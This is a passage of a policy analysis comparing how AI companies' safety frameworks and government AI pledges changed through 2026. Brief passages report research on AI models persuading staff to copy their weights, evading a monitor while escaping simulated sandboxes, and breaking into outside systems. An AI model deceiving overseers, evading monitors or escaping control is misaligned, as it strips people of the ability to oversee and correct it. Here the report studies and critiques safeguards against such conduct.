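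The newer rule can also be stricter. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI could keep developing the model once its score fell from critical to high. Version 2 requires critical models to meet the full standard during development, so the Safety Advisory Group could decide that a model still able to carry out attacks was too dangerous to develop further. The result would depend heavily on who sat in the group and what the company's leaders thought of its advice.

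Version 2's table of thresholds sets a looser condition for ending a halt in development than the 2023 version did. The 2023 version required sufficient safeguards to be in place before a model reached the critical level. The table halts development until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, which it could do without building them. This probably isn't a loophole, because version 2 plainly requires elsewhere that critical models have safeguards during development.

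In September 2026 OpenAI applied the newer rule to a critical model for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) found that Astra's safeguards met the "sufficiently minimize" standard. The company broadly released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Version 2 has no score after safeguards, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the 2023 rule would have permitted the release.

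### Removing "low" and "medium"

Version 2 keeps only the high and critical levels. In its changelog, OpenAI says it removed the other two because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work".

This is mostly fair for models without safeguards. OpenAI could release both "low" and "medium" models, so the difference had no direct consequence. But "medium" was also the highest risk level allowed for any released model, and safeguards had to bring more dangerous models down to it. Dropping the word made sense only because OpenAI was also dropping that limit.

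The lower levels were also meant to give early warning. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that monitoring gradations of risk would help it "get in front of escalating threats". The public could understand a move from "low" to "medium" as a warning, but a report that a model is below "high" doesn't show how far below. In Version 2, OpenAI partly makes up for this by promising to publish information about its test results for major releases, and to begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before formally deciding that it has.

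OpenAI also redefined the two levels it kept. "High" now means that a model significantly increases an existing kind of threat, and "critical" means that it creates a new kind with no ready precedent. This changed the treatment of some dangerous models:

- Known weapons: in 2023 a model was critical if it enabled anyone at all, even a person without training, to create a known biological or chemical weapon. Under version 2, this ability makes a model only high. OpenAI can therefore keep developing it with appropriate security and finish the safeguards against misuse before external release.
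- New weapons: in 2023 a model was high if it enabled an expert to develop any novel threat of this kind. OpenAI explained that even a weak new weapon was an early sign of catastrophic ones. Version 2 covers experts only at the critical level, where the new threat must be "highly dangerous".
- Cyberattacks: in 2023 one route to critical required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity across "all software projects". Version 2 requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model will reach the threshold sooner.

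The first two changes weaken the framework and the third strengthens it. The change for known weapons follows from the new definitions, because terrorists already try to use such weapons. But the definitions sort dangers by how new they are rather than by how many people they could kill. A known pathogen available to anyone who wants it could easily do more damage than a novel one that only a few experts can make.

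### Persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk in 2025, based on its criteria for which risks to track. Its 2023 scale had compared a model's persuasiveness with that of people. A "low" model was as persuasive as a poor article, and a "medium" one as persuasive as a typical op-ed or conversation. A "high" model matched a "country-wide change agent", someone able to shift opinion across a nation, and a "critical" one could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

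The first worked example in the 2023 framework is about persuasion. In it, a newly trained model scores "high" before safeguards, so OpenAI must delay its release until safeguards reduce the score to "medium". OpenAI must also secure the model against potential thieves, such as foreign disinformation groups.

OpenAI now relies on rules for persuasion that include its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying. These rules are a weaker commitment than the one they replaced. They can restrict what a model says and what customers do with it, but none of them sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must withhold a model.

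The category also covered deception and social engineering, meaning tricking people into giving up access or information. The suggested tests included whether a model could persuade OpenAI's employees to copy its weights to a new location or run code with a hidden backdoor. A model that escapes human control might well need such abilities, so OpenAI removed more than a rule about propaganda when it dropped the category. Version 2 restores part of this coverage in two research categories, neither of which has a fixed threshold. Long-range autonomy includes social engineering, and undermining safeguards includes deception.

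OpenAI supported its argument that persuasion needs answers from society as a whole by citing its work on content provenance, or records of where a picture or text came from. It sat on the steering committee of C2PA, which works on provenance, and supported state bills in Florida and California. Provenance records may help people recognize a fake video, but they are much less useful against a chatbot that persuades someone in a long private conversation, when the person already knows that a machine is writing.

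Mowshowitz found OpenAI's case for dropping persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". Mowshowitz also asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, and got the answer that the argument was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and that persuasion should return at least as a research category. A chatbot's opinion of its maker's policy carries little weight, but the recommendation is sensible because OpenAI was already using research categories for dangers it couldn't yet measure well.

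Mowshowitz accepted that other teams and society could handle persuasion at the medium level, but not at higher levels. He also argued that the whole point of such a framework is to track a risk long before it becomes a problem. OpenAI could have moved ordinary political misuse to its usage rules and kept a threshold for extreme persuasion, since the 2023 scale already separated the two.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

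The Charter's clause applied to a careful rival. In version 2, OpenAI added a competitor clause for a careless one, which the 2023 framework did not have. If another company develops or releases a model with high or critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change the safeguards it requires for that capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet these conditions:

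- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI reasons that a dangerous model elsewhere raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If attackers can get the same help from a competitor, blocking them at OpenAI prevents fewer attacks. The last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

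These conditions are stronger in some ways than earlier competitor clauses. Neither ARC Evals' proposal nor Anthropic's 2024 footnote required a company to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's. But ARC Evals had proposed that a company exhaust other remedies first and warn the authorities, and OpenAI's conditions require neither.

OpenAI's conditions only partly meet the objection in *Taking control* that worry about competitors can excuse broken promises. The most important condition, on overall risk, is easiest to satisfy when the rival is most reckless. If a competitor gives everyone a model that can help make a known pathogen, OpenAI can argue that weakening its own filters would add very little danger. It would still have to be more careful than the competitor, but that could be a very low standard. If two companies both had such a clause, each could weaken its safeguards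 slightly in response to the other, though each would have to judge the other's safeguards less protective than its own, and they couldn't both be right.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the competitor clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from dangerous models that other companies have already released. The framework doesn't apply the clause's conditions to this judgment, so OpenAI could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without ever announcing an adjustment.

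### Fine-tuned and distilled models

A footnote in version 2 covers models that OpenAI makes from existing ones. OpenAI can fine-tune a model by training it further, distill it by training another model to imitate it, or quantize it by storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run. If the original model fell below the high threshold, the new one will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe the new one is significantly more capable.

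OpenAI gives no reason for the footnote, but version 2 explains why the company wanted faster testing in general. It was releasing models more often, and advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before. In its announcement of version 2, OpenAI described the competitor clause and the removal of persuasion but did not mention the footnote.

The exemption is reasonable for quantized models, which usually lose a little ability, and for most distilled models, which tend to be weaker than the originals. It is more doubtful for fine-tuned models, because a model just below the high threshold could cross it after extra training on, for example, laboratory methods. OpenAI warned in 2023 that fine-tuning could bring out more of a model's ability in a particular risk category, so it planned to test fine-tuned versions.

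The exception for a significant increase in capability is also somewhat circular, because the best way to find out whether capability has increased is to test the model. OpenAI may have other evidence, such as the training data or routine test results. But in 2023 it planned to test often enough to catch any nontrivial change, whereas in 2025 it needed a reason to suspect a significant one.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

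When OpenAI published version 2 of the framework, it had no models at the critical level and expected to update it before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may have been at that level, OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. The revision would also better reflect future models' capabilities and operating environments. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI had already begun the rewrite.

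There was no sign of a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December. When OpenAI designated Astra critical on 1 September, it still gave the April 2025 definition of that level. It is unclear whether OpenAI's planned framework for safety cases in training will be part of the Preparedness Framework or a separate document. OpenAI's 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release, roughly the same areas the new version is supposed to cover.

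The update that OpenAI expected to make before it had a critical model therefore seems not to have come in time. OpenAI had not promised the update, and it did add safeguards while the old text remained in force. But version 2 covers the critical level in much less detail than the high one. For cyberattacks, it cites detailed standards for safeguards at the high level, but for the critical level it requires only that OpenAI specify standards before development continues.

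## Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

These four companies also loosened commitments, but less uniformly than Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025, Google DeepMind removed figures, names and a possible halt to development, then tightened other rules in 2026. Meta relaxed its rule on releasing dangerous models and added dozens of new commitments. Microsoft now promises to review its policy half as often, and xAI weakened a promise of outside testing without publishing an explanation.

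None of these four companies had promised anything about extinction in a policy, so they had no such commitment to abandon. DeepMind came closest. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement, and a year later Google named him among the leaders of the work on its first Frontier Safety Framework. But the framework never mentions extinction. It addresses "severe risks" and leaves misaligned AI to future versions. It takes its form from earlier policies, and cites METR, Anthropic and OpenAI as part of the discussion that informed it.

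Meta, Microsoft and xAI published their first policies in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* links them to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where companies agreed to publish such policies.

A change in wording weakens a commitment if it lets the company go ahead with a model it would have held back under the old text. Other changes mostly match a rule to what the company already does or what a law requires, and these may do little harm.

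### How Google's thresholds work

Google calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. Google runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold below the critical level. When a model triggers an alert, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. Most plans combine security for the model's weights with safeguards on its use.

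| | May 2024 | February 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example of faster AI research | 3X | 2x the 2020–2024 rate | No figure | No figure |
| When to test | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and three months of fine-tuning | "Regularly" | Before a new model's first outside release, then after material gains | Much the same |
| Safeguards not ready | "Would" put release or development on hold, or add precautions | Plan "may" include a hold | No release; no mention of a hold on development | Same |
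| Who approves | Not stated | Bodies "such as" three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Same |

### The missing "2x"

In September 2025, Google revised its lower threshold for AI research. It dropped the 2x example, replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates", and cut "can or" from the phrase "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development.

The figure was only an example, so Google had never strictly bound itself to it. The dates may matter more, because "historical rates" could refer to different periods. If AI progress ran at a pace of 1 until 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2 in 2026, the 2026 pace would be double the original rate but only a third faster than the year before.

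Without the words "can or", a model that could double the pace of research doesn't cross the threshold until someone has used it to speed up research. This fits Google's practice of judging the threshold partly by its own progress, but it weakens the commitment, because the company can learn of the acceleration only after it has begun. The earlier alert threshold partly offsets this.

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that most need strict measures. That description doesn't fit the research threshold, which became vaguer, but it is more defensible for cyberattacks. One of the two earlier cyber thresholds applied to models that cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold compared with 2024 tools. The single threshold that replaced them applies to models whose help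 would add expected harm at a severe scale. This is closer to what matters, since a much cheaper attack may still do little damage, but outsiders would find it harder to check.

Google has both narrowed and widened what its weapons thresholds cover. In 2024 it had a separate threshold for models that help experts develop novel biological threats. It removed that threshold in February 2025, when it extended the biological category to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. That September it widened the remaining threshold from "low-resourced" attackers to "low to medium resourced" ones.

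### Approvals and halts

The February 2025 version named the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would approve response plans. Google also assigned the AGI Safety Council to periodically review how the company carried out the policy. The version published seven months later named none of these councils and had an "appropriate governance function" decide whether a model was safe enough to deploy.

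Deleting the councils' names may not have changed who decides. The older text joined them with "and/or" without specifying which made the final decision, and the deletion doesn't show that Google dissolved them. But it makes Google less accountable, because outsiders no longer know which body to question and the company can reassign the decision without amending its policy.

The 2026 version has a short governance section that still doesn't name anyone. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organization GovAI, objects that the section doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

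Google weakened its rule on halts more clearly. In 2024 it promised a hold or extra precautions. By February 2025 it promised only a response plan that "may" involve a hold, and in September it deleted that too. Google now requires safeguards on use before release and before some internal uses, but "not further development". Development still depends on security, although Google can decide that security below the recommended level is adequate.

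In the same revision, Google tightened its rules on release. Previously, a governance body had to approve the safety case only before "general availability", meaning a public launch without significant restrictions. From September 2025, it had to do so before external deployments generally. The 2026 version lets Google skip the capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the governance body accepts the remaining risk.

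### What competitors do

Google revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 to take competitors' models into account in release decisions. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the "marginal risk added by our release is likely low". Stelling and colleagues report that the February version had no such provision.

That is correct for release decisions, but the February version did contain a related allowance for security. Google could adjust its recommended security levels if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version instead compares the model with public ones that have "weaker security". Google can therefore now relax its security because other developers protect their models poorly, rather than because experience with similar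 models suggested the capability was fairly harmless.

Google doesn't promise to disclose when it has relied on this reasoning, whereas OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes under its competitor clause. Google's allowance is narrower in one respect, since Google lists competitors' safeguards as a factor in releasing models that people might misuse but not models that accelerate AI research.

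In February 2025 Google also warned that its adoption of the whole policy "may depend" on whether other organizations adopted similar protocols. It deleted this very broad escape clause in September, but a narrower condition remains for models that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. Google recommends level 4 on RAND's five-level security scale for these models, but says the whole field must adopt that level. Anthropic reached much the same position a year after Google first did.

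A company can also satisfy Google's security condition without reaching the recommended level. One of the policy's examples of adequate security is protection that matches or exceeds what other developers give similar models. If its rivals stayed at level 2, Google could cite that example to justify level 3 for a model even though it recommends level 4.

### What Google added

Google added harmful manipulation as a risk area in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It also began requiring updates to the policy at least once a year.

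In April 2026, Google introduced a lower tier of "significant" harm with two Tracked Capability Levels, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that might evade oversight. These are separate from alert thresholds, which only warn that a model is approaching a critical level. Before releasing a model that has reached a tracked level, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and the governance function must accept that risk. If the model has reached a critical level, Google must also write a safety case.

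The 2026 version raised the recommended security for all three misuse thresholds from level 2 to a new "Security Level 2+". The additions are meant to stop insiders and well-funded criminal groups or other non-state attackers. They may include background checks for staff with sensitive access, checks of training data for tampering, and round-the-clock incident response. Google also slightly tightened its conditions for accepting risk by replacing the 2025 wording "if, for example", which left room for other justifications, with "if".

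The GovAI post calls version 3.1 a meaningful improvement and recommends that other companies consider similar lower thresholds. It also notes that the two levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which are undefined. The lower level will therefore help only if Google's staff can tell when a model has reached it.

### Meta's rule on release

Under its *Frontier AI Framework* in 2025, Meta would stop developing a model at the critical risk level if it could not mitigate the risk. The instruction for models at the high level was "Do not release". In April 2026 Meta replaced that instruction with "Deploy with mitigations" and recorded the change in its changelog.

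The paired texts that Zhu reproduces differ less than the new label suggests. The original policy already required Meta to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, which implied that it could then release the model. Under the new policy, Meta may deploy such a model only if validated safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. For external release, it also needs "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards withstand deliberate attacks. Zhu codes the change as a weakening but flags it as mixed.

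This change seems mostly to bring Meta's rule into line with its practice. The default has shifted toward release, but under both versions Meta must not release a model whose safeguards fail. Meta also kept an explicit limit on the remaining risk, whereas OpenAI dropped its limit in 2025. Much depends on how Meta interprets "strong" evidence. That standard should be especially hard to meet for any model whose weights Meta publishes, because users could remove the safeguards.

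The rest of the revision mainly expanded the policy. Zhu found 57 commitments in the new version with no counterpart in the first, which had only 49. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control to the two original areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the policy "more rigorous".

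The 57 additions don't by themselves offset the change to the release rule, because the count treats a duty to publish something as equal to a ban on release. But Zhu also found that Meta strengthened slightly more of its existing commitments than it weakened. On this evidence, Meta's policy has become stronger overall.

Meta did weaken its policy in a less visible edit in 2025. By 28 March, it had replaced the February file of version 1.1 without changing the version number. The original covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Meta deleted the words "match or", so the policy no longer covered models that only equaled the best available.

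### Microsoft's yearly review

In its first policy, Microsoft promised "an explicit discussion" every six months on how to improve the document. In the February 2026 version, it promises one at least every twelve months. The changelog describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" and does not mention that the interval doubled.

The explanation is plausible, since the EU Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to assess their frameworks at least once a year. But Microsoft softened its promise to match this legal minimum when it could have complied while keeping its six-month reviews.

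Google adopted the same interval, but this made its commitment stricter, because it had promised only "periodic" reviews before September 2025. A legal minimum can thus raise one company's standard while giving another a reason to lower its own. The change at Microsoft probably makes little practical difference if staff revise the policy whenever they find a serious problem. A fixed date matters more when nobody has noticed a problem, and a year is a long time in a field where Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

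The change applies to reviews of the policy. Stelling and colleagues found that, in the first version, Microsoft separately committed to re-evaluating models at least every six months, in case fine-tuning or new tools had made them more capable.

### xAI's outside testers

In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by trying to defeat them. Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the August version. The closest wording they found was that xAI "may also provide" vetted outside testers or government agencies with unredacted versions of its publications, which is much weaker than committing to let testers attack the safeguards.

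Zhu matches the February promise to a different sentence in the August text and treats the remark about unredacted documents as a separate disclosure commitment. Zhu still agrees that xAI weakened the promise, because the change affected who does the testing. xAI also loosened its emergency plans. In February it committed to notify law enforcement "immediately", but in August it wrote that it "may notify" them.

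These changes weaken xAI's written commitments, though the company could still use outside testers. The February document was a draft, and companies normally revise drafts before adopting them. But xAI published no account of the revision, so readers cannot tell whether it had found outside testing impractical, replaced it with something better or decided against it. Zhu found that xAI strengthened ten other commitments in the same revision, which it also left unannounced.

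## Government declarations, voluntary pledges and safety institutes

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 contain the clearest promise to stop in any voluntary agreement between AI companies and governments. They preceded the first policies of Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The other voluntary agreements mostly deal with testing, audits and reporting, and none sets a penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Governments have written about loss of control in several joint texts since 2023, but they did not use the word "extinction" at Bletchley, Seoul or Paris.

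Britain and the United States also founded institutes to test AI models, and in 2025 both dropped "safety" from the institutes' names. The British institute continued to study loss of control, while the American one received a narrower mandate and had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Eight more companies joined in September (The White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The full text of the commitments mentions neither extinction nor loss of control (The White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure,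 and Trustworthy AI*, 2023).

The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts try to make new models misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to share information about dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish reports on significant new models. Finally, they promised to help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, study societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

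Of the subjects listed for red-teaming, the closest to that May's warning is a model's capacity to copy itself. The list also includes weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, and bias. Companies agreed to give self-copying "significant attention", but they did not promise any particular action if a model could do it. A company could have found that its model copied itself, published the result and released the model anyway without breaking any of the eight commitments.

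The scope was also unclear. Commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which the text illustrated with GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" meant July 2023, the commitments soon covered almost every leading model, but if the frontier moves as models improve, a model that only equals the best one available is exempt. Meta created the same exemption in its own policy in 2025 when it deleted the words "match or".

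The journalists O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House called them only a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later scored sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using what the companies had publicly disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

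A zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence of protection, not that a company had left its weights exposed. The 2023 text asked companies to publish test results but not security information, and they have good reasons to keep security details from thieves. The low scores therefore mainly show that outsiders could not check whether companies kept the promise. The scores are also out of date, since they predate the current policies of Anthropic, Google and Meta.

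### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and named misalignment as one possible cause, describing it as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

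Despite this warning, the governments promised only to identify shared risks, build a scientific understanding of them and develop their own national policies, which might differ. No company signed the declaration, and a government would have found it hard to break because it set no limits.

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the companies made promises of their own. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to do the following:

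1. Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before training and before release.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.
3. Explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one.
4. Publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

Companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. The promise makes no exception for careless competitors. It is an if-then commitment of the kind Karnofsky described, but each company chooses its own thresholds and could set them too high for any model to reach.

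The company text from Seoul commits signatories to act on "severe risks" but leaves each one to decide which risks matter. Ministers were more specific in a separate statement the next day, which included models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or by copying themselves without permission.

Some companies missed the deadline. By March 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had not. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. The commitments included no penalties for these eight companies.

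### The later summits

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one, a year later, the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, dozens of countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It commended the work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the companies' commitments, but it did not mention loss of control or add any promise about frontier models. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain objected that the statement did too little on national security and lacked practical clarity about global governance, so its refusal is poor evidence that it had lost interest in severe risks.

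The subject returned in September 2026, after several incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They wanted companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.

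They also called on UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. The institution would resemble the agency OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023, but with fewer powers. The leaders of the United States, China and Britain were not among the original signatories.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), agreed by nine governments and nine companies on 9 November, goes further in some respects. It lists "model misalignment, including loss of control" among the risks that a common evaluation framework should address. The signatories include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Britain, Canada, France and Japan, but not Google, Meta, xAI or the United States.

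The developers committed to build mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. The declaration doesn't specify when developers must shut a model down, so a company could build these mechanisms and never use them. The Seoul commitments do require a company to stop in some circumstances, but they don't require it to prove that it can.

The rest of the declaration varies in firmness. Signatories "commit" to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, and to independent evaluation. This could become demanding if the authorities write strict standards. Signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting incidents in which developers lose control of an AI system. Governments also commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels, which would help outsiders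 learn of a broken promise.

### The American accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the July 2023 commitments, did not sign.

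Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

- Internal controls: the company monitors the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
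- Internal checks: a team makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- Outside audit: an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
- Board oversight: an independent committee of directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

None of the four layers mentions extinction or loss of control, but the controls on alignment and unintended hacking address part of the same danger. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the hacking clause with incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The accord is stricter than the 2023 commitments in that it covers training, whereas the 2023 red-teaming promise applied to major public releases.

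Weak controls would pass the audit if they worked as designed, because the auditor checks whether controls operate "as intended" and the company decides what it intends. The four layers also set no threshold at which a company must withhold a model. The reports go to the board, whereas the 2023 commitments required companies to publish theirs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily and praised the companies for policing themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start, and the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argued that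 only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race could reduce the risks.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December for these measures. By 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene the board committee.

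The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they need, and they have no deadline for finishing the audit. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that any repercussions for missing them are unknown. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which seems the better description. Still, the dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had none.

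The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders can't check whether companies are following the framework.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and on 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, which had arranged the later discussions, published ten principles. The headline of ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) presents them as a way to head off "existential risks". The foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), refers to "prudence at the frontier" and human accountability but doesn't mention "existential risks".

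LaCasse reports that under the principles, developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that people would also remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

It is unclear whether any company has promised anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation describes their representatives as contributors to the principles. It also says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. A company could sincerely endorse every principle without changing its frontier safety policy.

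| Text | Danger from the model itself | Firmest promise | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Self-replication, as a subject for testing | Test models and publish reports | Seven companies at first |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Issues of control" | Cooperate to understand the risks | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Left to each company | Don't develop or deploy if risks stay above the threshold | Sixteen companies at first |
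| Paris statement, February 2025 | Not mentioned | None on frontier models | Dozens of countries |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Loss of human control | None; it makes requests of companies and states | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Alignment and unintended hacking | Controls, audits and a board committee | Six companies |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Misalignment and loss of control | Build shutdown mechanisms | Nine companies, with nine governments |
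| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Loss of human control | Keep humans in control | Unclear |

### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

The British institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce on foundation models. Ministers soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. Its stated mission was to minimize surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. It planned to evaluate dangerous uses of AI, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control.

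In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement emphasized weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and the government set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the institute's work on societal impacts but kept loss of control within its remit.

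The institute's later publications support this reading. In December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. This research on whether people can still oversee AI systems appeared almost two years after the institute changed its name. The institute also tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's Astra models. These publications don't show how it divides its staff and money, but it would be unlikely to have produced them if it had abandoned the subject.

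The American institute changed more. The Commerce Department founded it as the AI Safety Institute within NIST, the national standards agency, and in June 2025 turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mandate was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mandate also included assessing foreign AI systems and helping protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad.

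These examples don't include loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" seems to favor dangers that have already appeared over those that researchers only predict. But the mandate doesn't forbid work on misaligned models. After the incidents of 2026, the center could reasonably treat a model that enters outside systems without permission as a demonstrable risk under the existing mandate.

The center may not have the means to do so. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Doing so could give them more influence over policy, but makes it harder for outsiders to trust that their test results are free of political pressure.

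By then the center had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records an order of 29 September replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The next day NIST edited its main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), which now uses the new term but still covers testing, guidelines and standards and links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies continued to write "AI".

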